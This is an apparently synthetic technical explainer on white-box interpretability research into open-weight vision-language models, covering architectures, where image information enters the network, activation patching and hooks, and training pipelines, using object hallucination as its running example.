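# Open-weight vision-language models and white-box interventions on their internal activations

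## What open-weight vision-language models are and what access to weights permits

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and generates text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and answer questions about pictures. Some companies offer their models only through a website or a programming interface. Others release open-weight models, which means they publish the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run the model.

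Whoever runs a model can also record and change the numbers it computes while producing an answer. White-box research uses a model's internal values or parameters, not only its text and output probabilities. Vision-language models sometimes describe things that are not in the picture, and much of the white-box research on them concerns this fault. For example, suppose a model is given a photograph of a kitchen counter with a plate, a knife and a blue kettle, and is asked "Is there a fork?" The correct answer is no, but the model generates "Yes".

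### From the photograph to the answer

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft released LLaVA-1.5 in 2023. Its parts are simple and many white-box studies still use it, so its smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, is a good example. The model resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 square patches. The vision encoder, a network that turns an image into feature vectors, then produces one vector for each of the 576 patches. The encoder mixes information across the grid, so the vector for a patch on the knife's handle also carries information about its surroundings.

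These vectors have 1,024 numbers each, while the language model works with vectors of 4,096. The connector, here a two-layer network, converts them to that size, producing 576 image tokens. Other models use different connectors, and some bring the image in elsewhere. A token is ordinarily a word or part of a word that the language model represents as a vector; an image token is a position in the same input sequence that holds image information instead. The question follows as a handful of text tokens, and the same layers of the language model then process both kinds of token.

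That machinery is a stack of 32 layers. Each position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A layer does this in two steps. Its attention sublayer moves information between positions. It consists of 32 attention heads, and each head computes, for every position, a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds in a weighted mix of what it finds there. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer will form, one head might put most of its weight on the patches around the plate and so bring in information about cutlery. The MLP sublayer, a small feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately, without looking at the others. Writing *h* for the residual stream at one position, and leaving out some normalisation steps, a layer computes:

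*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*, earlier positions)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

Both steps are additions, so the final vector is the sum of the vector that entered the stack and everything the 64 sublayers added to it. A researcher can therefore ask how much any single component (an attention head, an attention sublayer or an MLP sublayer) contributed. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024 attention heads.

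The output layer then compares the final vector at the last position with every entry in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The probability of "Yes" divided by that of "No" equals e raised to the power of the difference between their logits. If the logit for "Yes" is higher by 2, "Yes" is about 7.4 times as probable as "No". Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable next token, so the model outputs "Yes" whether its logit is higher by 2 or by 0.01.

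Nothing along this path guarantees that the answer depends on the picture. The language model was trained on a lot of text in which kitchens contain forks, and that association can raise the score of "Yes" whatever the 576 image tokens contain. Researchers call a model's tendency to predict from text patterns alone its language prior. A "Yes" could also have other causes. The encoder may have produced features for the knife that look like those of a fork, or the image tokens may have held the right information but no attention head carried it to the last position. All of these causes produce the same answer, and telling them apart is the main reason to look inside the model.

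### Object, attribute and relation hallucination

The invented fork is an object hallucination, in which the model names or affirms an object that the image does not contain. Calling the blue kettle red is an attribute hallucination, because the object is real but the property is wrong. Some benchmarks also classify wrong counts as attribute hallucinations. Saying the knife is on the plate when it is beside it is a relation hallucination, because both objects are real but the relation between them is wrong.

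Object hallucination gets most of the attention, largely because it is the easiest to score. A list of the objects in a photograph is enough to check whether it contains a fork. Colours are more open to dispute, and relations take more work to annotate because a scene with ten objects has 45 pairs. Much of the evidence therefore concerns whether objects are present, and an intervention that reduces object hallucination may not reduce errors about colour. A model can also make the opposite error, called a miss, by answering "No" when a fork is in plain view. An intervention that merely makes "No" more likely will reduce hallucinations but increase misses.

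### What a release contains

The term open-weight means only that a model's trained parameters can be downloaded. Qwen3-VL, a family of models that Alibaba released in 2025, is a typical case. Its weights are available under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows modification and commercial use, but Alibaba did not publish the training data. A fully open release also includes the training data and code. The current example among vision-language models is Molmo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, though only its 7-billion-parameter version is built on a language model with public training text, the institute's own Olmo. The 4-billion and 8-billion versions are built on an Alibaba language model whose training text is not public.

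Full openness is rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, which decides what counts as open-source software, and finds that none includes the data recipe the definition requires. Many releases fall between open weights and full openness. IT之家's *英伟达发布 1200 亿参数大模型 Nemotron 3.5 Super VL*, an October 2026 report from a Chinese technology news site, lists what the chip maker Nvidia published with its latest vision-language model: weights from before and after post-training (the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools), training recipes, datasets and reinforcement-learning environments. The two sets of weights are useful on their own for white-box work, because a researcher can check whether a component behind the phantom fork was already there before post-training.

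Apart from data, open-weight models also differ in their licences. Nvidia released the weights of an earlier model, NVLM 1.0, in 2024 under terms that let university groups probe the model freely but ruled out commercial use. Restrictions have since become more selective, and they tend to fall on the largest models. Alibaba released its 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 under Apache 2.0 in August 2026 but attached limits to the bigger Max model, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has its own licence, which Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes. Anyone may use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, but a company that sells access to it and bills more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.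 Products with over 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must show the model's name in their interface. Neither condition is likely to affect an academic laboratory.

### Levels of access

Access to a model comes in degrees, and each degree makes a new sort of experiment possible.

With access only to a model's text output, a researcher can ask it the fork question about 500 kitchen photographs without forks and count how often it answers "Yes". The researcher can also replace the photograph with a plain grey rectangle and ask again. If the answer stays "Yes", the photograph probably did not produce it. This is a coarse causal experiment, because it changes the input and observes only the final word.

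Output probabilities can reveal changes that don't alter the model's answer. Blurring the photograph might shrink the lead of "Yes" over "No" in log-probability from 2 to 0.3, but a user who sees only the text would get the same answer both times. Some methods also use probabilities to score each candidate word with and without the image, then favour the words that the image supports. Companies that sell access to closed models often return probabilities for only the few most likely candidates, or none at all, so the score for "No" may be missing.

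White-box work begins with activations, the vectors that the model computes for a given input. A researcher attaches a hook, a piece of code that records or replaces a layer's output during a run. Using recorded activations, the researcher can train a simple classifier on the residual stream and test whether it detects the absence of the fork, even in runs where the model answers "Yes". A successful classifier would show only a correlation, because the model may not use the information. To test for causes, the researcher can replace activations. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two photographs, one with a fork and one without, copies the output of a single head from one run into the other, and observes whether the gap between "Yes" and "No" changes. The researcher can also shift the model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to the activations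 while the model generates text.

After downloading a model, a researcher's ability to work at this level of access also depends on the software used to run it. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists vLLM, a serving program that by default answers requests with text, much as a closed company's interface does. The card also covers the Transformers library, where hooks are easier to attach because the model runs as ordinary Python code.

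Access to the weights also lets researchers compute gradients, which measure how the gap between "Yes" and "No" would respond to a tiny change in each activation. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all activations. Patching each of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads separately for 500 photographs takes 512,000 runs, while gradients give an approximate ranking of the same heads with 500 forward and backward passes. The approximation can fail when the change is large, so careful researchers then patch the top-ranked heads. Gradients also let researchers fine-tune the model, or search for a barely visible change to the photograph that flips the answer. Researchers can also make an edit permanent by changing the weights, and publish the altered model if the licence allows it.

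With access to the training data, a researcher can investigate where the association came from by counting how often captions of kitchens mention forks. They can also check whether the test photographs were in the training set, which would spoil the test. The decisive experiment is to remove or rebalance the kitchen captions and train the model again, but this takes far more computation than counting and also requires the training code.

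Developers of closed models can run every experiment described above on their own systems, because they hold the weights and the data. Anthropic did similar work in 2024 with its closed model Claude 3 Sonnet, finding an internal feature that responded to both photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and its name. Independent researchers cannot repeat such a result or test a rival explanation on the same model, and the developer decides which findings to publish. Open weights let outside researchers run these experiments and publish the results without depending on the developer.

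### The open models of December 2026

Some of those models are now very strong. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Moonshot had put the weights online a month before, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active for each token. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that a layer has many alternative MLP sublayers instead of one, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

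The newest open Qwen model is Qwen4-35B-A3B (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). It too is a mixture of experts, with 35 billion parameters in the language model and about 3 billion active, under Apache 2.0. The model page from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 57 billion parameters in total. The difference is presumably the extra embedding tables and prediction component that TechNode mentions, and a researcher needs memory for those as well. NVIDIA (2026) presents Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as a single model for text, images, documents and video. Google DeepMind published Gemma 4 in five sizes under Apache 2.0. All five accept images, and each has a pre-trained and an instruction-tuned variant.

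The last column below is simple arithmetic, at two bytes per parameter. It leaves out the further memory that activations and gradients take up.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Input besides text | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | images, video | 5.6 TB |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 12 billion | images, documents, video | 240 GB |
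| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 57 billion | about 3 billion | images, video | 114 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | all | images | 62 GB |
| A typical study model | 8 billion | all | images | 16 GB |

Most white-box studies use models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the table shows why. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one good graphics card with room left for hooks, and a student can run it half a million times. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* estimates that compressing Kimi K3.1 Pro to four bits per parameter would still leave about 1.4 TB, which is far more than any consumer card holds. The weights of a near-frontier model are free to download, but few outside groups can afford to run patching experiments on them, so the 93 days are a poor guide to how far white-box research trails the frontier.

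That matters because results from small models may not hold for large ones, and architecture is one of several reasons. In a mixture of experts, "the MLP sublayer of layer 20" is no longer one component, since the image tokens for the knife and the word "fork" may pass through different experts. Attention has changed too. According to TechNode, Qwen4-35B-A3B combines linear and sparse attention to save memory on long inputs. A linear attention layer typically keeps a running summary of earlier positions instead of computing a separate weight for each one, so a method that looks up how much weight a head puts on the plate cannot read that number directly.

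The larger models also reach their answers differently. Many generate a long stretch of reasoning before answering "Yes" or "No", and a mistake about the fork can enter at any point in it. Qwen4-35B-A3B lets the user switch this reasoning off, which makes the experiment cleaner, but people seldom run the model that way. Some models also use tools to work on the image. In results that IT之家 reproduces, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 39% of ZeroBench, a set of hard visual puzzles, within five attempts without tools and 63% when it could run Python code. A study of a single pass through the network does not examine the cause of that difference.

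The errors also change from older models to newer ones. A current frontier model may correctly interpret a photograph of a kitchen that LLaVA-1.5 gets wrong, and when it does get a photograph wrong, the cause may be something other than the language prior.

Results from small models still have value. Large models are also stacks of layers that add to a residual stream, so most of the methods carry over even where the findings may not. A study can easily repeat its experiment across model families and sizes. Gemma 4 suits this well, and an effect that holds steady from its smallest version to its 31-billion-parameter version deserves more trust than one seen in a single model, though Kimi K3.1 Pro is about ninety times larger than even that version.

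## How architectures differ and where the image enters the network

LLaVA-1.5 takes in an image once, as 576 tokens placed before the question. Other models bring the image in at several layers, condense it into a few dozen vectors, or keep it out of the token sequence. These differences determine where a researcher can erase the image or copy part of it from one run to another. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, ran one patching experiment on five models and had to write a separate adapter for each of the four model families.

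### Projection into the token sequence

LLaVA-1.5 is the easiest design to work with. It divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. The connector converts each patch vector separately, so the token in row *r* and column *c*, counting from zero, has index 24*r* + *c* among the image tokens. If the plate covers columns 10 to 16 and rows 8 to 13, it has 42 tokens, starting at index 202. Other tokens will also contain some information about the plate, because the encoder has already mixed information across the grid.

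The language model receives the image only through the connector's 576 output vectors, so a researcher who replaces them replaces the whole image. The researcher can also edit the same positions at any later layer, but by then the text positions contain information copied from them.

Recording these activations takes a lot of storage. Each position has 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers, and each number takes two bytes at half precision:

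576 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 150,994,944 bytes, or about 151 MB

Five hundred photographs need about 75 GB. Keeping only the last position of each prompt reduces that to 131 MB for all five hundred.

InternVL, a model family from Shanghai AI Laboratory, also uses an MLP connector but first divides a large photograph into tiles. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version whose encoder produces 1,024 vectors per tile, which the model packs into 256 image tokens. In the Flash variant, a router compresses some tiles further, to 64 tokens, depending on how much content they hold. This halves the number of image tokens with almost no loss in performance, but it complicates patching. Adding a fork to the photograph could change how strongly the router compresses the tile containing it, and the runs with and without the fork would then have different numbers of image tokens.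 A researcher should compare the counts before copying activations between runs.

Inside the language model, text positions read from the image tokens, and every layer also updates those tokens. *Just MLPs* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these two roles. Lei and colleagues trained small adapters to predict each layer's image tokens in Qwen3-VL-4B directly from the connector's output, which let them skip the updates. The average score over nine benchmarks fell from 80.1 to 74.4, but the score on POPE, whose questions are about whether an object is in the image, fell only from 89.3 to 87.6. Answering a question like the one about the fork therefore seems to require little of the computation that the layers do at the image positions. However, the adapters learned to imitate the full model, so this doesn't establish that the original network does nothing useful there.

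### Resampling to a fixed number of tokens

InstructBLIP, which Salesforce released in 2023, has a more elaborate connector called a Q-Former, a small transformer with 32 learned query vectors. Each query attends to all the patch vectors from the encoder and collects a weighted mixture of them. A linear layer then converts the 32 results into image tokens for the language model.

None of these tokens corresponds to a particular location in the photograph. A researcher can estimate where a token's content came from using the attention weights inside the Q-Former, but there is no set of tokens for the plate as there is in LLaVA. Copying tokens between photographs is still well defined, because image token 7 always comes from the same learned query. But that token may encode cutlery in one photograph and the window in another, so swapping all 32 tokens is easier to interpret than swapping one.

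InstructBLIP also feeds the question into the Q-Former. "Is there a fork?" and "Describe the image" therefore produce different image tokens from the same photograph, so a comparison between two photographs has to keep the wording fixed. The Q-Former can also lose information. If a classifier can detect a knife in the encoder's output but not in the 32 image tokens, no change to the language model will recover that information.

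### Cross-attention layers

Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision keeps the image features outside the token sequence. In its 11-billion-parameter version, 8 of the 40 layers are cross-attention layers, in which text positions supply the queries and the image features supply the keys and values. All eight receive the same image features. The residual stream has no image positions to read or patch, only a placeholder that marks where the image belongs.

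A researcher can change the image features before any cross-attention layer uses them, which replaces the image for all of these layers, or change the output of a single layer. The attention maps in these layers are unusually easy to interpret because all their weight falls on the image. To remove the image, the researcher should skip all eight layers entirely, because each also contains an MLP that would keep changing the text positions if only the attention were zeroed.

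Text positions pick up image information at the first cross-attention layer, layer 3, and carry it forward in their own residual streams, so swapping the image features only from layer 20 onwards does not remove it. The attention sublayer of layer 3 is also the one that Liu and colleagues found most strongly associated with correct answers in this model.

Liu and colleagues found that the logit lens, which applies the output layer to intermediate activations to see which words they favour, was less informative for Llama. In the other four models, the layers they had labelled helpful or harmful by patching differed in the expected way when the model hallucinated, but in Llama the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.43). They attribute this to Llama's mix of two kinds of layer, which is plausible, though one exception among five models is weak evidence.

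### Discrete image codes

Meta's Chameleon represents an image as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A separate network, the image tokeniser, compares each region's features with a fixed list of 8,192 code vectors and keeps only the index of the nearest one. A 512 × 512 pixel image becomes 1,024 of these codes, which the language model looks up in its embedding table as it does words. VILA-U, also from 2024, uses several codes per position, each encoding what the previous ones left out, and its tokeniser is trained to match images with text.

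The codes form a grid, so the plate is as easy to find as in LLaVA. A researcher can replace the codes in that region with those of an empty counter and still give the model the kind of input it saw in training, whereas adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings produces vectors that match no code. The tokeniser may also have lost the relevant detail. To check, a researcher can use its decoder to turn the codes back into a picture. If the knife looks like a fork in that picture, the search for a cause can start with the tokeniser.

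### DeepStack: one image entering at four points

Qwen3-VL, which many current studies use, has a connector like other projection models. It merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one image token. The model also uses a method called DeepStack, described in Qwen's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), in which three further connectors take features from three levels of the vision encoder and add them to the residual stream at the image positions, in the first three layers of the language model. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, gives the encoder layers as 8, 16 and 24. Meng, Yang and colleagues introduced the method in *DeepStack* (2024) and used it to fit 2,880 visual tokens from a high-resolution image into 576 positions. Qwen's version adds features ranging from fine detail to whole objects without lengthening the sequence.

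In a standard experiment, the researcher corrupts the image tokens at the input of the language model and then restores components one at a time. In Qwen3-VL, this corruption does not remove all image information, because DeepStack adds intact image features afterwards.

Rahman measured a closely related effect with video questions. Shuffling the frames lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.738 to 0.570. Copying the activations of the unshuffled run into the image positions at layer 0 raised it to 0.723, about 1.5 points short of the original. Copying them at the inputs of layers 0, 1 and 2 raised it to 0.736, essentially closing the gap. In Molmo2 and PerceptionLM, which have no DeepStack, copying at layer 0 alone restored accuracy completely. The three-layer patch doesn't affect DeepStack's last addition, which happens after the hook at layer 2, but this evidently made little difference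 on these questions.

The size of the leak depends on the question, so 1.5 points is not necessarily negligible. When Rahman switched DeepStack off, the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions lost only about one point on TempCompass, but they lost 14 and 6 points respectively on TVBench questions about the direction of movement. Recognizing a small fork could well depend on the detailed early features too, though Rahman tested the models on videos and not on questions about objects.

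Liu and colleagues' noise test does not clearly contradict this. They added Gaussian noise at layer 0, with three times the standard deviation of the clean image tokens, and accuracy dropped to near chance in all five models, including Qwen3-VL-8B. But noise added to the residual stream stays there and can drown out features that arrive later. Accuracy near 50% on yes-or-no questions is also weak evidence that the information is gone, because a model that always answers "No" scores 50% on a balanced set, whatever its activations contain.

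Changing the pixels is safer, because it affects all four points of entry. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) does this for a hallucination detector by running the model again with a plain grey image of the same size. Corrupting vectors instead requires corrupting DeepStack's three inputs as well. A hook at the input of layer 3 captures the complete image activations. A hook on the output of layer 2 misses the last addition, because the code makes each addition after a layer has returned its output.

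Newer models may not need this precaution. In the configuration file for Qwen3.5-9B on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the list of DeepStack layers is empty. Researchers can check this in a minute before reusing code written for Qwen3-VL, since its successors may work differently.

### Positions in two dimensions

Attention needs some signal of token order. Most current models rotate each query and key vector by an angle that depends on its position, so the score between two tokens reflects their distance. In the Qwen models, every token has three position numbers, for time, height and width. For a text token all three are equal, as *Qwen-3D* (2026) explains, so the scheme works like the ordinary one-dimensional kind. Earlier versions gave each axis its own block of rotation frequencies, which hurt performance on long videos. Qwen3-VL interleaves the axes across the frequencies,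 so each axis gets both fast and slow rotations.

A token's index in the sequence therefore differs from its position number. With patches of 16 pixels and 2 × 2 merging, a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels gives 20 × 15 = 300 image tokens. The text after it continues from the largest image coordinate, so the position numbers advance by only 20. Photographs of different shapes shift the question's position numbers by different amounts, so activation-patching experiments should use pairs of the same size.

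Patching the residual stream also does not transfer positions, because each attention sublayer applies the rotation afresh. Rahman reversed the position numbers of a video without changing its pixels, and the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 0.703 to 0.655. Accuracy stayed at 0.655 after the exact clean activations were patched in at the input of layer 3. The damage arose from layer 3 onward, where attention still used the reversed positions.

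Models also differ in how much they rely on position numbers. Rahman played video frames backwards but kept their original position numbers, so that pixels and positions indicated opposite directions of movement. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers matched the pixels on 65% of the questions, while Molmo2-8B's matched the positions on 67%. Molmo2-8B could describe a backwards video correctly when pixels and positions agreed. Molmo2 also lets image tokens attend to later image tokens, while Qwen3-VL lets them attend only to earlier ones. PerceptionLM has position numbers like Molmo2's and attention like Qwen3-VL's, and its results fell between those of the other two models, so neither feature alone explains the difference.

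### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture of experts changes only the MLP sublayer and leaves the attention maps as they are. An unofficial diagram, *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture*, gives typical numbers. At each token position, the router scores 256 experts and keeps the eight highest-scoring ones. The layer sums their outputs using weights from the router, then adds the output of a shared expert that runs for every token.

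Choosing 8 experts out of 256 allows about 400 trillion combinations, and patching can change which experts are chosen. If a researcher alters the residual stream slightly and the ninth-ranked expert overtakes the eighth, the output jumps. A gradient does not predict this jump because it only describes small, smooth changes while the selected experts stay the same.

Patching the sublayer's combined output before looking at single experts makes sense because that output exists for every token. The researcher should also record which experts the router selects in both runs. If the selections differ, repeating the experiment with the selection fixed shows how much of the effect came from the change in experts.

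### Linear attention in Qwen3.5

Linear attention causes more trouble because it removes the attention map. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family introduced it on a large scale in February 2026. *Qwen3.5* (Willison, 2026) reports that the family's first open model combined linear attention with a mixture of experts and had 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token. The 9-billion-parameter version has ordinary MLPs and is small enough for white-box work. According to Qwen's model card, this version's 32 layers form eight groups, each with three linear-attention layers (Gated DeltaNet) followed by one full-attention layer.

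In full attention, a position compares its query *q* with the key *k* of every position up to its own, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the value vectors *v* with those weights. The weights are the attention map. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) sets out the alternative. If the weight is a plain product of query and key, one can rearrange the sum:

Σ*ⱼ* (*kⱼ* · *qₜ*) *vⱼ* = (Σ*ⱼ* *vⱼ* *kⱼ*ᵀ) *qₜ* = *Sₜ* *qₜ*

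The matrix *S* is the layer's memory of earlier positions. Its size is fixed, so each token takes the same amount of computation however long the input is. The drawback is interference. If the keys for the knife and the spoon are similar, a query for one also retrieves part of the other.

DeltaNet reduces this interference by correcting the memory as it writes. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) gives the update rule, and Gated DeltaNet adds a retention gate *α*:

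*Sₜ* = *αₜ* *Sₜ₋₁* (*I* − *βₜ* *kₜ* *kₜ*ᵀ) + *βₜ* *vₜ* *kₜ*ᵀ

Here *I* is the identity matrix, *kₜ* has length one, and *β* is a write gate between 0 and 1. The bracket removes a share *β* of what the memory held under the current key, and the last term writes the new value in its place. The gate *α* lets old content fade. In Qwen3.5-9B, each linear layer has 32 such matrices of size 128 × 128, for a total of 524,288 numbers. A full-attention layer in the same model uses the same number to store the keys and values of 256 tokens.

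*Look at Where You Think* (2026) works around the missing attention maps by studying only the 128 full-attention heads of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, which attend to every image token directly. This is reasonable for finding where the model retrieves visual detail, but it leaves out what the linear-attention layers contribute. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrid language models, linear attention constructs the query and full attention performs the lookup. That work did not test images, but if the same holds for them, an error in a linear layer might cause a later full-attention head to attend to the wrong part of the counter.

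Blocking the image is also harder in Qwen3.5 than in LLaVA. In LLaVA, attention is the only direct route from image positions to text positions, so a researcher can cut that route by stopping text positions from attending to image positions. In Qwen3.5, image information also reaches later text through the memory, so the researcher has to block both routes. Lei and colleagues block each route separately in Qwen3.5-4B.

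It is possible to compute something like an attention map for a linear layer. Expanding the update rule gives the contribution of an earlier position *j* to the readout at position *t*:

weight(*t*, *j*) = *βⱼ* *kⱼ*ᵀ [ ∏*ᵢ₌ⱼ₊₁…ₜ* *αᵢ* (*I* − *βᵢ* *kᵢ* *kᵢ*ᵀ) ] *qₜ*

*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) does this for earlier architectures such as Mamba-2. The weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so they are not shares of attention in the usual sense. They also depend on everything written to memory in between, because a later patch with a similar key can erase an earlier one. *DeltaTrace* (2026) instead traces each token's contribution to the output backwards through the chain of memory updates.

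Methods that work on the residual stream, such as activation patching and steering vectors, remain usable because linear-attention layers add their output to it as other layers do. Even in the eight full-attention layers, the attention map doesn't reliably show how much a head passes on, because a learned gate multiplies the attention output. A head can put most of its attention weight on the plate and still pass on very little.

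### Attaching a hook and checking it

The following pseudocode, modelled on PyTorch, the software library behind most of this work, uses a hook to read and edit the image positions after layer 20:

```
mask = (input_ids[0] == image_token_id)   # true at image positions

def hook(layer, inputs, output):
    h = activations in output             # batch × positions × width
    if h.shape[1] != len(mask):           # cached step: one new token
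        return output
    saved = copy(h[0, mask])              # read
    h = copy(h)
    h[0, mask] = edit(saved)              # write
    return output with h in it

handle = language_model.layers[20].attach(hook)
logits = model(photograph, question)
handle.remove()
```

Before any experiment, the researcher should set `edit` to return its input unchanged and confirm that the logits exactly match those from a run without the hook. Any difference means the hook itself disturbs the computation, perhaps by converting numbers to another format. Both runs must use the same batch size and attention code. Fast attention implementations never store the attention map, so requesting it can switch the model to slower code that rounds differently. Wang and Lai made a similar check and confirmed that the output matched normal generation with their intervention off. Setting the image positions to zero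 is also a useful test, because if the logits don't change, the hook is probably on the wrong layer or never ran.

The image positions need checking too. Some older LLaVA code keeps a single placeholder in the input and expands it to 576 vectors inside the model, so every text position after the image shifts by 575. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* documentation describes an input that marks each position as text, image or video. The number of image positions should match the expected grid, and one can test the layout by painting a black square in one corner of the photograph and seeing which image tokens change most. It also helps to look at the image after preprocessing, because some versions of the LLaVA-1.5 code pad a wide photograph to a square while others crop it, and cropping can remove a fork at the edge of the counter.

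Caching causes subtler errors. During generation the model processes the whole prompt once, stores the keys and values of every position, and then handles one new token at a time. A hook written for the full prompt will find only one position at these later steps, which is why the pseudocode checks the length. An edit to the image tokens at layer 20 persists through the keys and values that later layers store, but a steering vector meant to act on each new word has to be added again at every step. A cache from before the edit still holds the old values, so the researcher should discard it. A good test is to run the same prompt with and without the cache. The answers should match, except in rare cases where rounding decides between nearly tied tokens.

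Wang and Lai's method removes an object that the model has wrongly mentioned and resumes generation from the point before it. With ordinary attention, the method shortens the cache to that point. In Qwen3.5's linear layers, the memory already includes the effect of the removed words, so the method has to save snapshots of it during generation and restore one.

Ready-made tools don't always support images. TransformerLens, a widely used library for studying language models, loads only the text part of Qwen3.5, according to its documentation page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_5 module*. To study how the model answers a question about a photograph, a researcher has to attach hooks to the full model in the Transformers library.

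| Design | Place of entry | Spatial mapping | Suitable interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP projection (LLaVA-1.5) | Image positions, before layer 0 | One token per 14-pixel patch | Replace or patch image tokens; block attention from text to image |
| MLP projection with tiles (InternVL3.5) | Image positions, before layer 0 | Grid within each tile, coarser for some tiles in Flash | As for LLaVA, with equal token counts in both runs |
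| Q-Former (InstructBLIP) | 32 positions, before layer 0 | None fixed; estimate from Q-Former attention | Swap all 32 tokens; compare information before and after the Q-Former |
| Cross-attention (Llama 3.2 Vision) | 8 of 40 layers | Attention from text to image features | Replace the features; skip or patch cross-attention layers |
| Discrete codes (Chameleon, VILA-U) | Image positions, as vocabulary codes | Grid of codes | Exchange codes by region; decode them to inspect losses |
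| DeepStack (Qwen3-VL) | Before layer 0, then added in layers 0, 1 and 2 | One token per 2 × 2 patches | Change the pixels or all four inputs; patch from the input of layer 3 |
| Linear and full attention (Qwen3.5) | Image positions, before layer 0 | One token per 2 × 2 patches, but no positions in the linear layers' memory | Patch the residual stream; block memory writes and full-attention reads separately |

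## How training pipelines differ and what they change inside the model

Models with the same architecture can differ internally because their developers trained different parts on different data. Nearly every vision-language model starts from an existing vision encoder and an existing language model. Developers then join the two over several stages, choosing at each stage which parameters to update and which to freeze. If the resulting model answers "Yes" to the question about the fork, the error may come from the language model's original training text, from image captions, or from the questions and answers used later in training. How well a researcher can tell these sources apart depends on the training stages and on what the developer published about them.

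### The two-stage recipe

The first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), set the pattern of training in two stages. In the first stage, the developers trained only the connector, which was a single matrix in this version, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. The vision encoder and the language model stayed frozen, so the connector had to produce vectors from which the unchanged language model could predict the caption. In the second stage, the developers kept the vision encoder frozen and trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images.

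LLaVA-1.5 kept the two stages. It was trained on 558,000 caption pairs and 665,000 instruction examples, according to *Contrastive Vision-Language Alignment Makes Efficient Instruction Learner* (2023). This was very little data even then, yet LLaVA-1.5 had the best overall results on 12 benchmarks. Because of this, the LLaVA-1.5 paper, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), questioned whether models need much caption training.

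OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's original 158,000 instruction examples from captions and object positions, without access to the images. Where it mentioned a plausible object that wasn't in the image, such as a fork in a kitchen, LLaVA learned to hallucinate in the same way.

Even during instruction tuning, Salesforce updated only InstructBLIP's Q-Former, the network that condenses the image into 32 tokens. The version built on the chat model Vicuna-7B therefore contains Vicuna-7B unchanged, which a researcher can confirm by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Any effect of the vision training on an answer has to pass through those 32 tokens, whereas in LLaVA-1.5 it can also come from changes to the language model.

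LLaVA-1.5 permits a similar test halfway through training, because its developers also released the connector from the end of the first stage. A researcher can attach it to the original Vicuna to get a model trained on captions but not on visual instructions. If that model already favours "Yes" for the fork, the second stage did not create the error. The model may answer clumsily, so the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits is a better measure than the text it generates.

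### Three larger pipelines

Qwen3-VL's training started in much the same way. Its developers first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text in images. That is some 200 times as much as in LLaVA-1.5's first stage, counting 576 image tokens per picture. They then trained the whole model in three more stages, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. The first two used about a trillion tokens each, and the last used 100 billion tokens for very long inputs. All three included text-only data to preserve the language model's abilities.

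Qwen3-VL's post-training had three steps. Supervised fine-tuning used about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only. Distillation trained the smaller models to imitate a stronger one, and reinforcement learning rewarded good answers on tasks such as mathematics and locating objects. Distillation used only text and updated only the language model, so the language model inside a small Qwen3-VL was trained further without images after it had learned to use them. This might strengthen the language prior, but outsiders can't test that without the checkpoints from before and after distillation.

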